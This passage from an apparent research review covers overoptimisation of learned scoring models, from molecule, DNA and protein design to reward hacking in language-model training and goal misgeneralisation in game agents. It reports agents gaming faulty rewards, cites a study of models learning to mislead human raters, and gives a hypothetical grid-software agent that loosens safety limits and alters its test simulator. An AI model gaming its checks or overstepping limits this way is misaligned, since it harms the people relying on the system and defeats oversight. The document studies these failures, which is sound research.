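In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz and colleagues (2019) studied searches for molecules that act on a particular protein. They took three datasets from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured activity, and split each into random halves. For each dataset they trained three random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and used the share of trees that voted "active" as the predicted score. They trained the first forest on one half, and the search optimised its score. They trained the second, a model control, on the same half with a different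 random seed, and the third, a data control, on the other half.

As the search raised the first predictor's score, both control scores levelled off far below it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search had found features that raised one predictor's score without generalising to the others. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising. This method requires withholding a large part of the data from the predictor that guides the search, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few hundred molecules.

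Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned an assumption behind this conclusion. If ordinary molecules that score highly on one predictor don't score highly on the others, the search isn't needed to explain the gap. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical variants of those molecules to smooth the estimates, and compared the predictors' scores without running a search.

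Among the molecules that the first predictor scored highest, its scores already differed from the data control's by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the protein EGFR, the first predictor's highest scores were between 0.5 and 0.6, and the data control gave the same molecules less than 0.2. The datasets had at most 842 molecules each, of which between 40 and 140 were active, so it isn't surprising that predictors trained on different halves learned different things.

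Langevin and colleagues then calculated what control scores to expect during a search. For each score the search reached, they drew control scores from set-aside molecules with a similar score. The control scores in the actual searches never fell below the resulting 95% ranges, so the optimiser's curse acting on noisy predictors could alone explain the gap. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out exploitation by the search. The comparison is weakest at the highest scores, where there were few or no set-aside molecules.

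Next they built two tasks on which the predictors agreed from the start. For one, they paired similar molecules and put one molecule from each pair in each half of the data. For the other, they kept one of the original datasets but used more trees and required at least three molecules at the end of each branch, which makes it harder for a tree to memorise a single example. On both tasks, the control scores stayed close to the optimised score throughout the search. However, they also started these searches from the set-aside molecules, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random part of ChEMBL. This meant the searches began inside the training domain, which may explain some of the improvement.

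Even then, many of the molecules were poor. One search method produced repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which drug developers would not want. Predictors that have all learned from the same narrow range of molecules can share errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a molecule is good. The two image classifiers also made some of the same mistakes. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* (2025) describes a similar problem with docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. A generator can raise the score by adding long, flexible chains that touch more of the protein, but the chains make the molecule harder to produce and less able to enter cells.

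The experiments compare predictors with one another and don't measure the molecules' true activity. They do suggest an easy check before starting a search, comparing several predictors on the highest-scoring held-out examples.

### Unconstrained search on Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared search methods on eight offline design tasks. The simplest method trains a neural network on the data to predict a design's score, then performs gradient ascent. It starts from the 128 best designs in the data and changes each one 200 times, always in the direction that most increases the predicted score.

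Two of the other methods try to avoid designs on which the predictor is unreliable. Conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) learns the distribution of designs in the data and gradually shifts it towards designs with high predicted scores, giving less weight to designs that would be unusual in the original data. Conservative objective models (COMs) also use gradient ascent, but they train the predictor with a penalty for overestimating the scores of designs unlike those in the data.

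Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Scores are normalised separately for each task.

| Task | Source of the true score | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | CbAS | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | Laboratory data | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DNA, 10 letters | Laboratory data | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
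| Drug-like molecule | Random forest | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Neural network layout | Training the network | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Superconductor | Random forest | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Body of the robot Ant | Simulation | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Body of the robot D'Kitty | Simulation | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Controller of the robot Hopper | Simulation | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.14 | 2.06 |

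Plain gradient ascent beat the best known design on four tasks and came close on two more. On Hopper, one of the four, its results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. On Ant and the drug-like molecule, its best design scored about half as much as the best starting design, so optimisation had made good designs worse. The Ant result was consistent between runs, but the molecule result varied a lot.

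The difference between Ant and the eight-letter DNA task probably has to do with distance from the data. The DNA training set contains half of all possible sequences, so the search can't go far from a measured one. An Ant body has 60 adjustable dimensions, and 25,000 examples cover very little of that space.

COMs beat the best known design on every task, although only narrowly on some. Its conservatism lowered its score on superconductors, where plain gradient ascent did better. A simpler precaution is to train five predictors and maximise the lowest of their scores. This raised the result from 0.31 to 0.65 on the drug-like molecule and from 0.29 to 0.48 on Ant, although the Ant score was still below that of the best body in the data.

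The benchmark makes success easier in two ways. Trabucco and colleagues removed the highest-scoring designs from most of the training sets, so they knew that better designs existed. Reporting the best of 128 designs also gives a method full credit for one excellent design even if the other 127 are useless. This is reasonable if a laboratory can test all 128, but it would be a poor way to judge a system that acts on its first choice.

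For the molecule and superconductor tasks, the "true" score is itself a prediction. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) leaves out both, along with Hopper, because their scores are inaccurate or noisy. The DNA and robot-body results are more reliable, and include the clearest success and the clearest failure of plain gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent also depends on settings such as the number of steps, which an engineer can't tune without true scores. In *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gradient ascent on DNA sequences that control gene activity markedly improved a stand-in for the true score at first. The predicted score then kept rising, and a gap opened between it and the stand-in.

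A search can find a design better than any in its data when the parts of a design contribute separately to its score. Suppose one known design has an excellent front half and another has an excellent back half. If the score is roughly the sum of the two contributions, a predictor can learn each from the data, and the search can combine the two halves into a better design, even though the data contain no example of that combination.

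### Why ordinary error estimates fail for designs

Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023) explain in *Is novelty predictable?* why it is difficult to avoid bad designs by estimating how uncertain each prediction is. A search for a protein with properties nobody has seen has to go outside the training data, where the predictor is least trustworthy.

Conformal prediction is a standard way to put error bars on any predictor. In its simplest form, it uses the predictor's errors on held-out examples. If 90% of those errors are smaller than 0.5, an interval of 0.5 either side of a new prediction will contain the true value about 90% of the time. This works when the new example comes from the same source as the held-out examples, because its error should then be like theirs. A designed protein comes from a different source, so its error may be much larger.

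Engineers can correct for many natural distribution shifts by giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. When the new inputs are designs, engineers don't know what they will be until they have trained the predictor and run the search. The designs also depend on the training data, since different data would have produced a different predictor. Fannjiang and Listgarten call this dependence feedback covariate shift.

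Bayesian methods give a range of plausible values for each prediction, and the range is usually wider for designs further from the training data. But a 90% range isn't guaranteed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The range for a given protein is also the same whether an engineer picked it at random or a search picked it for its high score.

Fannjiang, Listgarten and three others extended conformal prediction to feedback covariate shift in 2022. Their intervals account for the search method and widen as the designs move away from the training data. The guarantee holds on average over training sets and designs, so it gives little assurance about any one protein. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore think the method is most useful for deciding how hard to search. For fluorescent proteins, for example, the intervals widened more slowly in searches for brighter blue light than in searches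 for brighter red, so searching harder was less risky for blue.

The correction needs the same probability ratios as the coverage coefficient, C, with the training data in place of the reference policy. As a result, n measured examples are worth roughly

n / C

examples after weighting. With 2,000 measured proteins and C = 100, that leaves about 20. Most search methods don't supply these probabilities either, and estimates of the ratios become unreliable as the two distributions move apart.

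In "Is Novelty Predictable?", Fannjiang and Listgarten argue that the answer depends on how novel the design is. Prediction may already be nearly reliable for a modest improvement to a known property, but a protein that catalyses an entirely new reaction is a much harder target. A predictor that captured the true causes of a property would be reliable even for novel designs. Nobody has such a predictor, but engineers can build in partial knowledge, such as the fact that a protein's properties often depend mostly on the separate effects of its amino acids, with relatively few important interactions.

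### Proteins made in the laboratory

In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) tested how far a search can move from the training data before the proteins it finds stop working in the lab. They used GB1, a small bacterial protein that binds to antibodies, and trained their predictors on measurements of nearly every version of it with one or two mutations (changed amino acids).

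The experimenters first trained 100 copies of one network with different random seeds. The copies agreed on proteins with up to two mutations but disagreed more and more beyond that, and some of their predictions were too extreme to be plausible. The experimenters then used eight predictors to design proteins with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. Two of the eight combined the 100 copies, by taking either the median prediction or a cautious one near the bottom of the range. Each predictor produced 41 designs for each number of mutations, or 1,968 in total across all eight. Yeast cells made the proteins and carried them on their surface. The experimenters could then measure whether each protein appeared there, which usually requires it to fold properly, and whether it bound to antibodies.

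Designs with five or ten mutations often worked, but success fell sharply after that. Nearly all the five- and ten-mutation designs from the two simplest predictors bound better than natural GB1. One of these predictors adds up the separate effects of the mutations. Single copies of the more complex networks produced few such strong binders, but the two combined predictors did about as well as the simple ones. The most heavily mutated design that clearly bound had 20 mutations. It came from the cautious combined predictor and bound much more weakly than natural GB1.

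Before making any designs, Fahlberg and colleagues tested the predictors on 121,174 proteins with four mutations. The additive predictor was the least accurate, and a network that used the protein's structure was the best at finding the strongest binders. In the laboratory, however, the additive predictor's designs included far more strong binders than the network's. An engineer relying on the earlier test would therefore have chosen the wrong predictor for a design search, even though the test proteins were already outside the training domain.

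Some of the more complex networks' designs with as many as 50 mutations, which share only about a tenth of their sequence with natural GB1, still appeared on the yeast but didn't bind. The networks seem to have learned something general about folding but failed to preserve the part of the protein that binds the antibody. The simple predictors' designs usually didn't appear at all this far from natural GB1. An earlier GB1 study, *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* (2021), found a similar limit with five designs. Only the one closest to the natural protein dissolved properly when made.

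In closer tests, the best designs gave a stronger binding signal but bound at about the same concentration as natural GB1, so the improvement may not have been quite the one the designers wanted. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the original measurements partly recorded how slowly the protein lets go of the antibody, and that the predictors therefore learned to favour slower release.

The successful GB1 designs resemble the easy Design-Bench tasks. The training data covered nearly every possible single mutation, and the simple predictors mostly combined mutations already known to help. The designs stayed within a few mutations of measured proteins, and the experimenters could test many at once. The combined predictors had the further advantage that errors peculiar to one copy mattered less.

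A more recent experiment used much less data. *Biophysics-based protein language models for protein engineering* (2025) introduces METL, a predictor trained first on simulations of protein physics and then on laboratory measurements. After training on measurements of only 64 versions of green fluorescent protein, METL guided the design of new versions with five or ten mutations, some of which included amino-acid changes absent from those 64. Many designs gave a stronger total signal than the natural protein, perhaps because cells made more of them or they were more stable, but none was intrinsically brighter. The simulations may have helped METL keep the protein stable but provided little information about brightness, which the designers wanted to increase.

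Other recent work relies on second predictors. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* (2025) checks DNA designs with a classifier trained on a different kind of measurement, because a search may have overoptimised the first predictor. In *RosettaSearch* (2026), a language model proposes protein sequences to maximise a structure predictor's confidence, but this confidence became a less reliable measure of quality as the search continued. When the language model had access to the natural protein's sequence, it sometimes returned that sequence.

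*Inference-Time Steering Across Scaffolds and Epitopes for Sample-Efficient De Novo Nanobody Design* (2026) tested a search method for designing nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. The search could build on six starting frameworks and favoured whichever scored best on one structure predictor. A single framework accounted for 53% of its candidates, but none of those designs passed a second structure predictor, which predicted that they would attach to the target differently. The search still produced the most usable designs overall, as judged by the second predictor. Dropping frameworks between rounds according to the second predictor's scores reduced the waste, but those scores are also predictions, so a high one doesn't guarantee that a nanobody will bind in the laboratory.

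## Whether a more capable agent does better or worse

A more capable agent may start from a better policy, search harder for high predicted scores, or understand more about the predictor and the people who built it. These advantages can affect the true score differently, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The effect of the starting policy is the easiest to test, because researchers can swap in a larger language model while keeping the reward model and optimisation method fixed.

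### A better starting policy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against a 12-million-parameter reward model and then against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less from optimisation. The true scores of the two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton had thought the larger policy might overoptimise sooner. The gap between predicted and true scores was also almost the same. In best-of-N the KL divergence depends only on N, so both policies did best at about the same number of draws.

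One possible reason comes from the error bound √(C·e²). At a given N, the coverage coefficient C is about the same for any starting policy, so a better policy changes the bound only through e², the predictor's mean squared error on that policy's ordinary outputs. If the reward model was about equally accurate on both policies' ordinary outputs, the bound would be about the same for both.

A better policy could change that error in either direction. In the earlier example, 1% of outputs are worthless but get the top predicted score, and best-of-16 picks one of them 15% of the time. If a better policy produces such outputs only 0.1% of the time, the figure falls to 1.6%. But if the better policy also writes more persuasively, and 2% of its outputs are bad answers that look excellent to the predictor, the figure rises to 28%, even if the policy's average output has improved.

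Recent experiments with larger policies have had mixed results. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters that learned to answer medical questions. A fairly weak model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria and supplied the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked its verdicts. All three policies reached similar rewards. The panel scored the larger ones higher, but the share of newly credited criteria that it rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three. This is close to what Gao and colleagues found, with a bigger range of sizes.

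*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a less reassuring result. Its reward models are language models that judge answers, and some of them reason before giving a verdict. Under a reasoning judge, the policy with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak of the four tested, but its quality began to fall at about training step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run. Under a judge that gave its verdict directly, larger policies did better. These results don't directly conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who measured KL divergence rather than training steps, because the larger policy may have moved further from its starting point in each step. Even so, stopping every run at step 320 would leave the 4-billion-parameter policy at about its best and the 8-billion-parameter policy well past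 its peak.

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, larger models exploited the reward less, though the rate was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model under the best combination of reward and training data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects earlier results on model size and reward hacking, which are also mixed. Size alone therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much a model will exploit its reward.

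### A stronger search

The best-known evidence that more capable agents can do worse is a 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who trained agents in simulated environments with faulty rewards. They varied the size of the agent's network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward but lower on the true one. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold, because the agent switched to a qualitatively different behaviour.

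A calculation shows how gradual improvement can cause such a drop. Suppose an agent completes any single step of a plan with probability p. A plan that doesn't exploit the predictor takes one step and, if it works, earns a predicted and true score of 0.6. A plan that exploits the predictor takes ten steps and, if they all work, earns a predicted score of 1 and a true score of 0. Failed plans earn nothing. Exploiting the predictor gives the higher expected predicted score when p¹⁰ is greater than 0.6·p, which happens once p passes about 0.945.

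| Reliability per step, p | Better plan for the agent | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Honest | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.94 | Honest | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | Exploit | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.99 | Exploit | 0.90 | 0 |

Up to p = 0.94, every improvement in the agent raises the true score, so an engineer extrapolating from those results would expect further gains. The engineer would get no warning from the predicted score either, since it rises only from 0.56 to 0.60 at the switch. Pan and colleagues proposed looking for anomalous behaviour instead of relying on trends.

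The faulty rewards in these experiments were formulas, not learned predictors, so the experiments are better evidence about search than about how often learned predictors have exploitable errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses the pandemic, blood-glucose and traffic simulators to test a way of correcting a faulty reward with simulated human preferences.

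### A reward with too little information

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it. In their model, the designers fix the reward once, before the agent learns about its surroundings. The reward can be a formula or a learned predictor, but it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The agent then learns exactly what every policy would lead to and follows the one with the highest expected reward.

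Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that know nothing about people's preferences. One follows a policy chosen without any information, like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is as capable as the main agent but maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained network. It would rearrange the world to maximise that output, and people would almost certainly hate the result. The researchers call an agent's performance catastrophic if its average true score falls below a chosen threshold between the average true scores of these two agents.

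In a simplified version of the argument, one outcome in a thousand is safe and has a true score of 1, and all others have a true score of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designers don't know which one when they fix the reward. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest reward in that group, so for a 50% chance of safety, a safe outcome must have the highest reward in about half the groups. This takes about 4 bits of information per group on average. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the total is about 4 billion bits.

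The general result is

information in the reward ≥ D / a

Here a is the attainability, which is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the surroundings it might face. In the example it is one in a billion. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability equal to the average true score of the agent with the arbitrary reward. (The full theorem adds half a standard deviation to the second probability.)

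With less information, the agent in the example can do no better than this:

| Information in the reward | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1 million bits | 0.24% |
| 100 million bits | 2.9% |
| 1 billion bits | 17% |
| 4 billion bits | 50% |

Uninformed policies might be safe 90% of the time in the same world, because an agent that achieves nothing leaves things roughly as they were. A person choosing between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiment would hardly help. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is much larger than 4 billion bits. For a coding agent at a company, an outcome is a whole record of future requests, data and logs. They guess that specifying one safe record might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of safe records to be sure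 the agent could attain one.

The same reward can be useful to a weaker optimiser. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that receives a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They prove that, however few bits the reward may carry, some reward within that limit and some penalty strength give a higher true score than the uninformed policies achieve. The only condition is that some of those policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law.

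A strong penalty works because the agent stays among ordinary policies and can favour the highly rated ones only slightly. As the penalty weakens, the true score initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between predicted and true scores among ordinary policies, so any reward with a positive covariance helps at first. In the proof, the restrained and unrestrained agents both know what every policy would lead to, so the difference in their results comes from how strongly they search. But engineers can't use the theorem to work out how strong the penalty should be.

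### What the theorem assumes

The proof treats the true scores of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad doesn't help in judging a similar one. This is a strong assumption, since people train predictors to generalise. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping outcomes into cells that share a true score. They argue that this need not reduce the requirement, because when one outcome is out of reach, similar ones usually are too.

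Whether that is right depends on how broad the cells are. Suppose one of them is "the electricity stays on and nobody gets hurt". A capable agent could probably reach it in nearly any circumstances, so *a* would be close to 1 and the requirement in the example would fall from 4 billion bits to about four. But a predictor may not recognise that cell outside its training domain. It may have learned "no power cuts" instead, which also covers some terrible outcomes. The theorem doesn't determine which categories a real predictor learns, and this was much of what Yudkowsky and Legg disagreed about.

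Engineers usually build a reward model from a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing, which contains a great deal about what people like and dislike. That information also counts towards the requirement, so the number of comparisons can badly understate how much the reward conveys.

The most important assumption is that the reward is fixed. In the example, the designers need 4 billion bits only because they have to prepare for a billion possible groups. If they could wait until the agent had found out which group it can reach, they would need only about ten bits to pick out a safe outcome from that group, since one in a thousand is safe. Marklund and colleagues recognise that continued feedback could reduce the information needed, and suggest that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. This only works if people see the options before the agent does something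 irreversible, and can tell which ones are safe. An agent that maximises its current reward may also have no reason to wait for a correction. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against giving an extremely capable agent a frozen predictor, but a much weaker one against giving it a reward that people keep updating.

An uninformed policy is also an odd thing to compare an agent with, since nobody would want to deploy one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), by the same three researchers, instead uses two reference points, the value of deploying no agent and the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. The further an agent moves the value from the first towards the second, the worse the catastrophe. Suppose the first is 0.9 and the second is 0.1. A robot that breaks a vase might reduce the value to 0.899, about 0.1% of the way. An agent that reduced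 it to 0.3 would have moved it three-quarters of the way.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Greater capability looks more helpful when a model learns from flawed labels and doesn't search for high scores. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models on correct labels and had them label new examples, with some mistakes. They then trained much larger models on those labels. If a student simply copied its teacher, it would be exactly as accurate as the teacher. To measure how much better it did, they used

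share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct labels. A student with 70% accuracy, a teacher with 60% and a ceiling of 80% would give a share of one half.

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level model. With the smallest teacher, adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost none with the smallest teachers.

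Students did worst at predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers, the task that matters most for reward models. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues raised this to 30–40% by first training the student on the answers without their ratings, and by stopping training at the best moment. But they used correct labels to find that moment, and nobody would have those labels when using the method as intended.

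A student can beat its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. A student that learns a general rule will tend to learn the right one if the teacher mislabels random examples, but if the teacher labels every long answer as good, the student can learn that rule just as easily as the right one. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But on the preference task, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors.

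*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions from theory. Its bounds depend on how good the teacher is and on what the training objective rewards, and they imply that students shouldn't train for too long. For some measures of error, and under further assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree.

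Burns and colleagues think their results may be too optimistic about how well humans can supervise more capable models. The student models had not been trained to imitate small language models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, including people's mistakes. Many of the tasks were also probably in the students' original training data.

These students were learning to match labels on ordinary inputs, which is much safer than maximising the labeller's output. Consider again the predictor that overrates 1% of outputs and scores the rest correctly. A student that copied every one of its mistakes would still be right on 99% of ordinary outputs, and a more capable student might correct some of those mistakes. But best-of-256 against the same predictor picks an overrated output 92% of the time. A maximising agent decides what to produce, so it can choose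 an overrated output every time, and extra capability helps it find one.

Engineers could train a strong reward model on weak labels and then optimise an agent against it. This might help, because the predictor would become more capable along with the agent. It would also let the agent choose the predictor's inputs again. Burns and colleagues didn't train an agent against their reward models, and listed this as a question for future work.

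### Knowing what was meant

Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent earns reward for reducing power cuts and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit and equipment shuts down to prevent damage, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes.

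An agent able to do this may understand that the company would object, but its reward depends only on power cuts and test results. In his original charge of contradiction, Hibbard also confused what an agent knows with what its reward measures. If the company instead based the reward on what its engineers thought after reading every change, the agent's understanding could help it avoid changes they would dislike, but it could also help the agent describe a bad change in a way they would accept.

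An agent that understands the predictor's errors can also reach them without a long search. In the example with 1% of outputs overrated, it could produce only overrated outputs. Each would then be 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, giving C = 100 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Since e is 0.1, the bound √(C·e²) is 1, which equals the agent's average error. Best-of-256 has about the same KL divergence, but it needs 256 draws per answer and still picks a good output 8% of the time. An agent that knows about the errors can also target rare ones that random sampling would miss.

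There is little experimental evidence about agents of this kind. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* seemed to show a similar effect, in which models became better at persuading people of wrong answers. But an ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, identified problems with the experimental set-up and failed to reproduce the result in the one setting it examined. The effect may still occur in other settings or with more capable models.

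Burns and colleagues hope to put a model's understanding into the predictor. They argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have a good idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so weak labels might only need to draw this knowledge out. If that worked, a more capable model would make a more accurate predictor. But the 10% recovered on ChatGPT preferences suggests that ordinary training on weak labels draws out only a small part of what the model could learn from correct labels.

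## Whether the trained agent seeks the predictor's maximum at all

An agent that understands a predictor's errors has a reason to exploit them only if it is trying to get high predicted scores. Best-of-N always behaves as if it had this goal, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning may not. Engineers can switch the predictor off when training ends, and from then on the policy's behaviour depends on what it learned. The policy may therefore pursue something other than high predicted scores even if the predictor was accurate, and may never look for flaws if the predictor had any.

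### What a reward does to a policy

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the agent tries an action, and the training algorithm compares the reward with the reward it expected. It then adjusts the policy's parameters by

change = learning rate × (reward − expected reward) × gradient of log P(action | situation)

The gradient points in the direction that makes the action more probable, and the reward only sets the size and sign of the change. An action becomes more likely in similar situations if it earned more reward than expected, and less likely if it earned less. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, and outputs that the agent never tries earn no reward.

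Suppose one output in ten million triggers a flaw in the predictor, and training samples 100,000 outputs. If the odds stay the same throughout, training has about a 1% chance of ever rewarding the flaw, whereas a search through every possible output would certainly find it. If one output in 10,000 triggers the flaw, training will sample about ten such outputs and make the flaw more likely to be triggered each time.

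The policy that answered every maths problem with one empty sentence probably arose because the training process searched for high-scoring behaviour, which didn't require the policy itself to seek a high score. Overoptimisation during training is therefore weak evidence that the finished policy will search for new flaws in the predictor.

### Running right instead of collecting coins

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in agents of this kind. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

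The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The reward was still correct, since agents received it only for getting the coin. These agents therefore scored poorly, unlike agents that exploit a faulty reward, which score highly on it.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The trained agents ran into the coin more often than that, so it apparently had some influence on them.

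The failure became much rarer when the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000). The other 98,000 levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin. Training on those levels taught the agent to deal with new obstacles, but couldn't teach it to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

CoinRun also allows a direct comparison between an agent and a predictor used in its training. Each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. Training used the critic's estimates to judge whether an action had turned out better than expected. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and across 950 images its values did not clearly depend on whether a coin was visible.

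Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent seeking high estimates would have stopped there. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Training with a predictor's output had not made the actor seek that output. But the actor had never met a permeable wall in training, so it had never been rewarded for stopping at one. The critic also differed from a reward model in that it estimated future reward instead of scoring outputs.

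Other games produced different substitutes for the rewarded goal:

- A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the experimenters spread the cheese over a larger region near the corner during training, the mouse found it more often in tests, but it relied on location until the region was quite large.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
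- An agent rewarded for opening chests with keys trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

Choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designers cared about shape, and the agent could not have learned from its training that they did. In the key game, the agent learned to value a means to the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitutes are often easier to learn because they are simpler or come up more often, much as people care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

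Calling any of this behaviour goal-directed requires showing that it isn't just a set of fixed reactions. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness by comparing how probable the behaviour would be under each explanation. In a small grid world, they calculated both probabilities for paths they had constructed. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while aimless wandering had a 7% probability. The calculation is too large for games like CoinRun, so "go right" remains a description that fits the behaviour well. The experiments also don't show that the agents internally search for ways to go right.

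### Which features the agent comes to pursue

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what an agent will pursue from its training history. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents, 12 trained on one object each and 96 trained on one object and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They used 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and included a colour and two shapes that the agents had never seen in training.

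The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then predicted that the agent would prefer the higher-scoring object in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right about 90% of the time. But the agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects, so these preferences were fairly weak.

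Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses of other colours to red objects of other shapes, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds. The reward was equally accurate for both agents. Image-processing networks of this type are known to favour shape, so other kinds of network might learn different preferences.

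Earlier training also left lasting effects. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two objects shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young's model of this process gives each feature a value and adds the values to get the object's total, v. The agent reaches the object with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). Simulated training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until v reaches a fixed level, which the fitted model puts at about 1.4, equivalent to an 81% chance of reaching the object. If every feature is equally easy to learn and all values start at zero, the model gives these results:

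| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the last row, red already supplies half the required value when the second round begins, so cross gains little before learning stops. Diamond keeps its value because no reward ever lowers it. This agent would prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross, even though its latest training rewarded only red crosses.

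In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 constants to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The fitted model identified the preferred object in 88% of the pairs that weren't near-ties, measured on the same data used for fitting. This figure drops to 79% without the runs in which the agent reached neither object.

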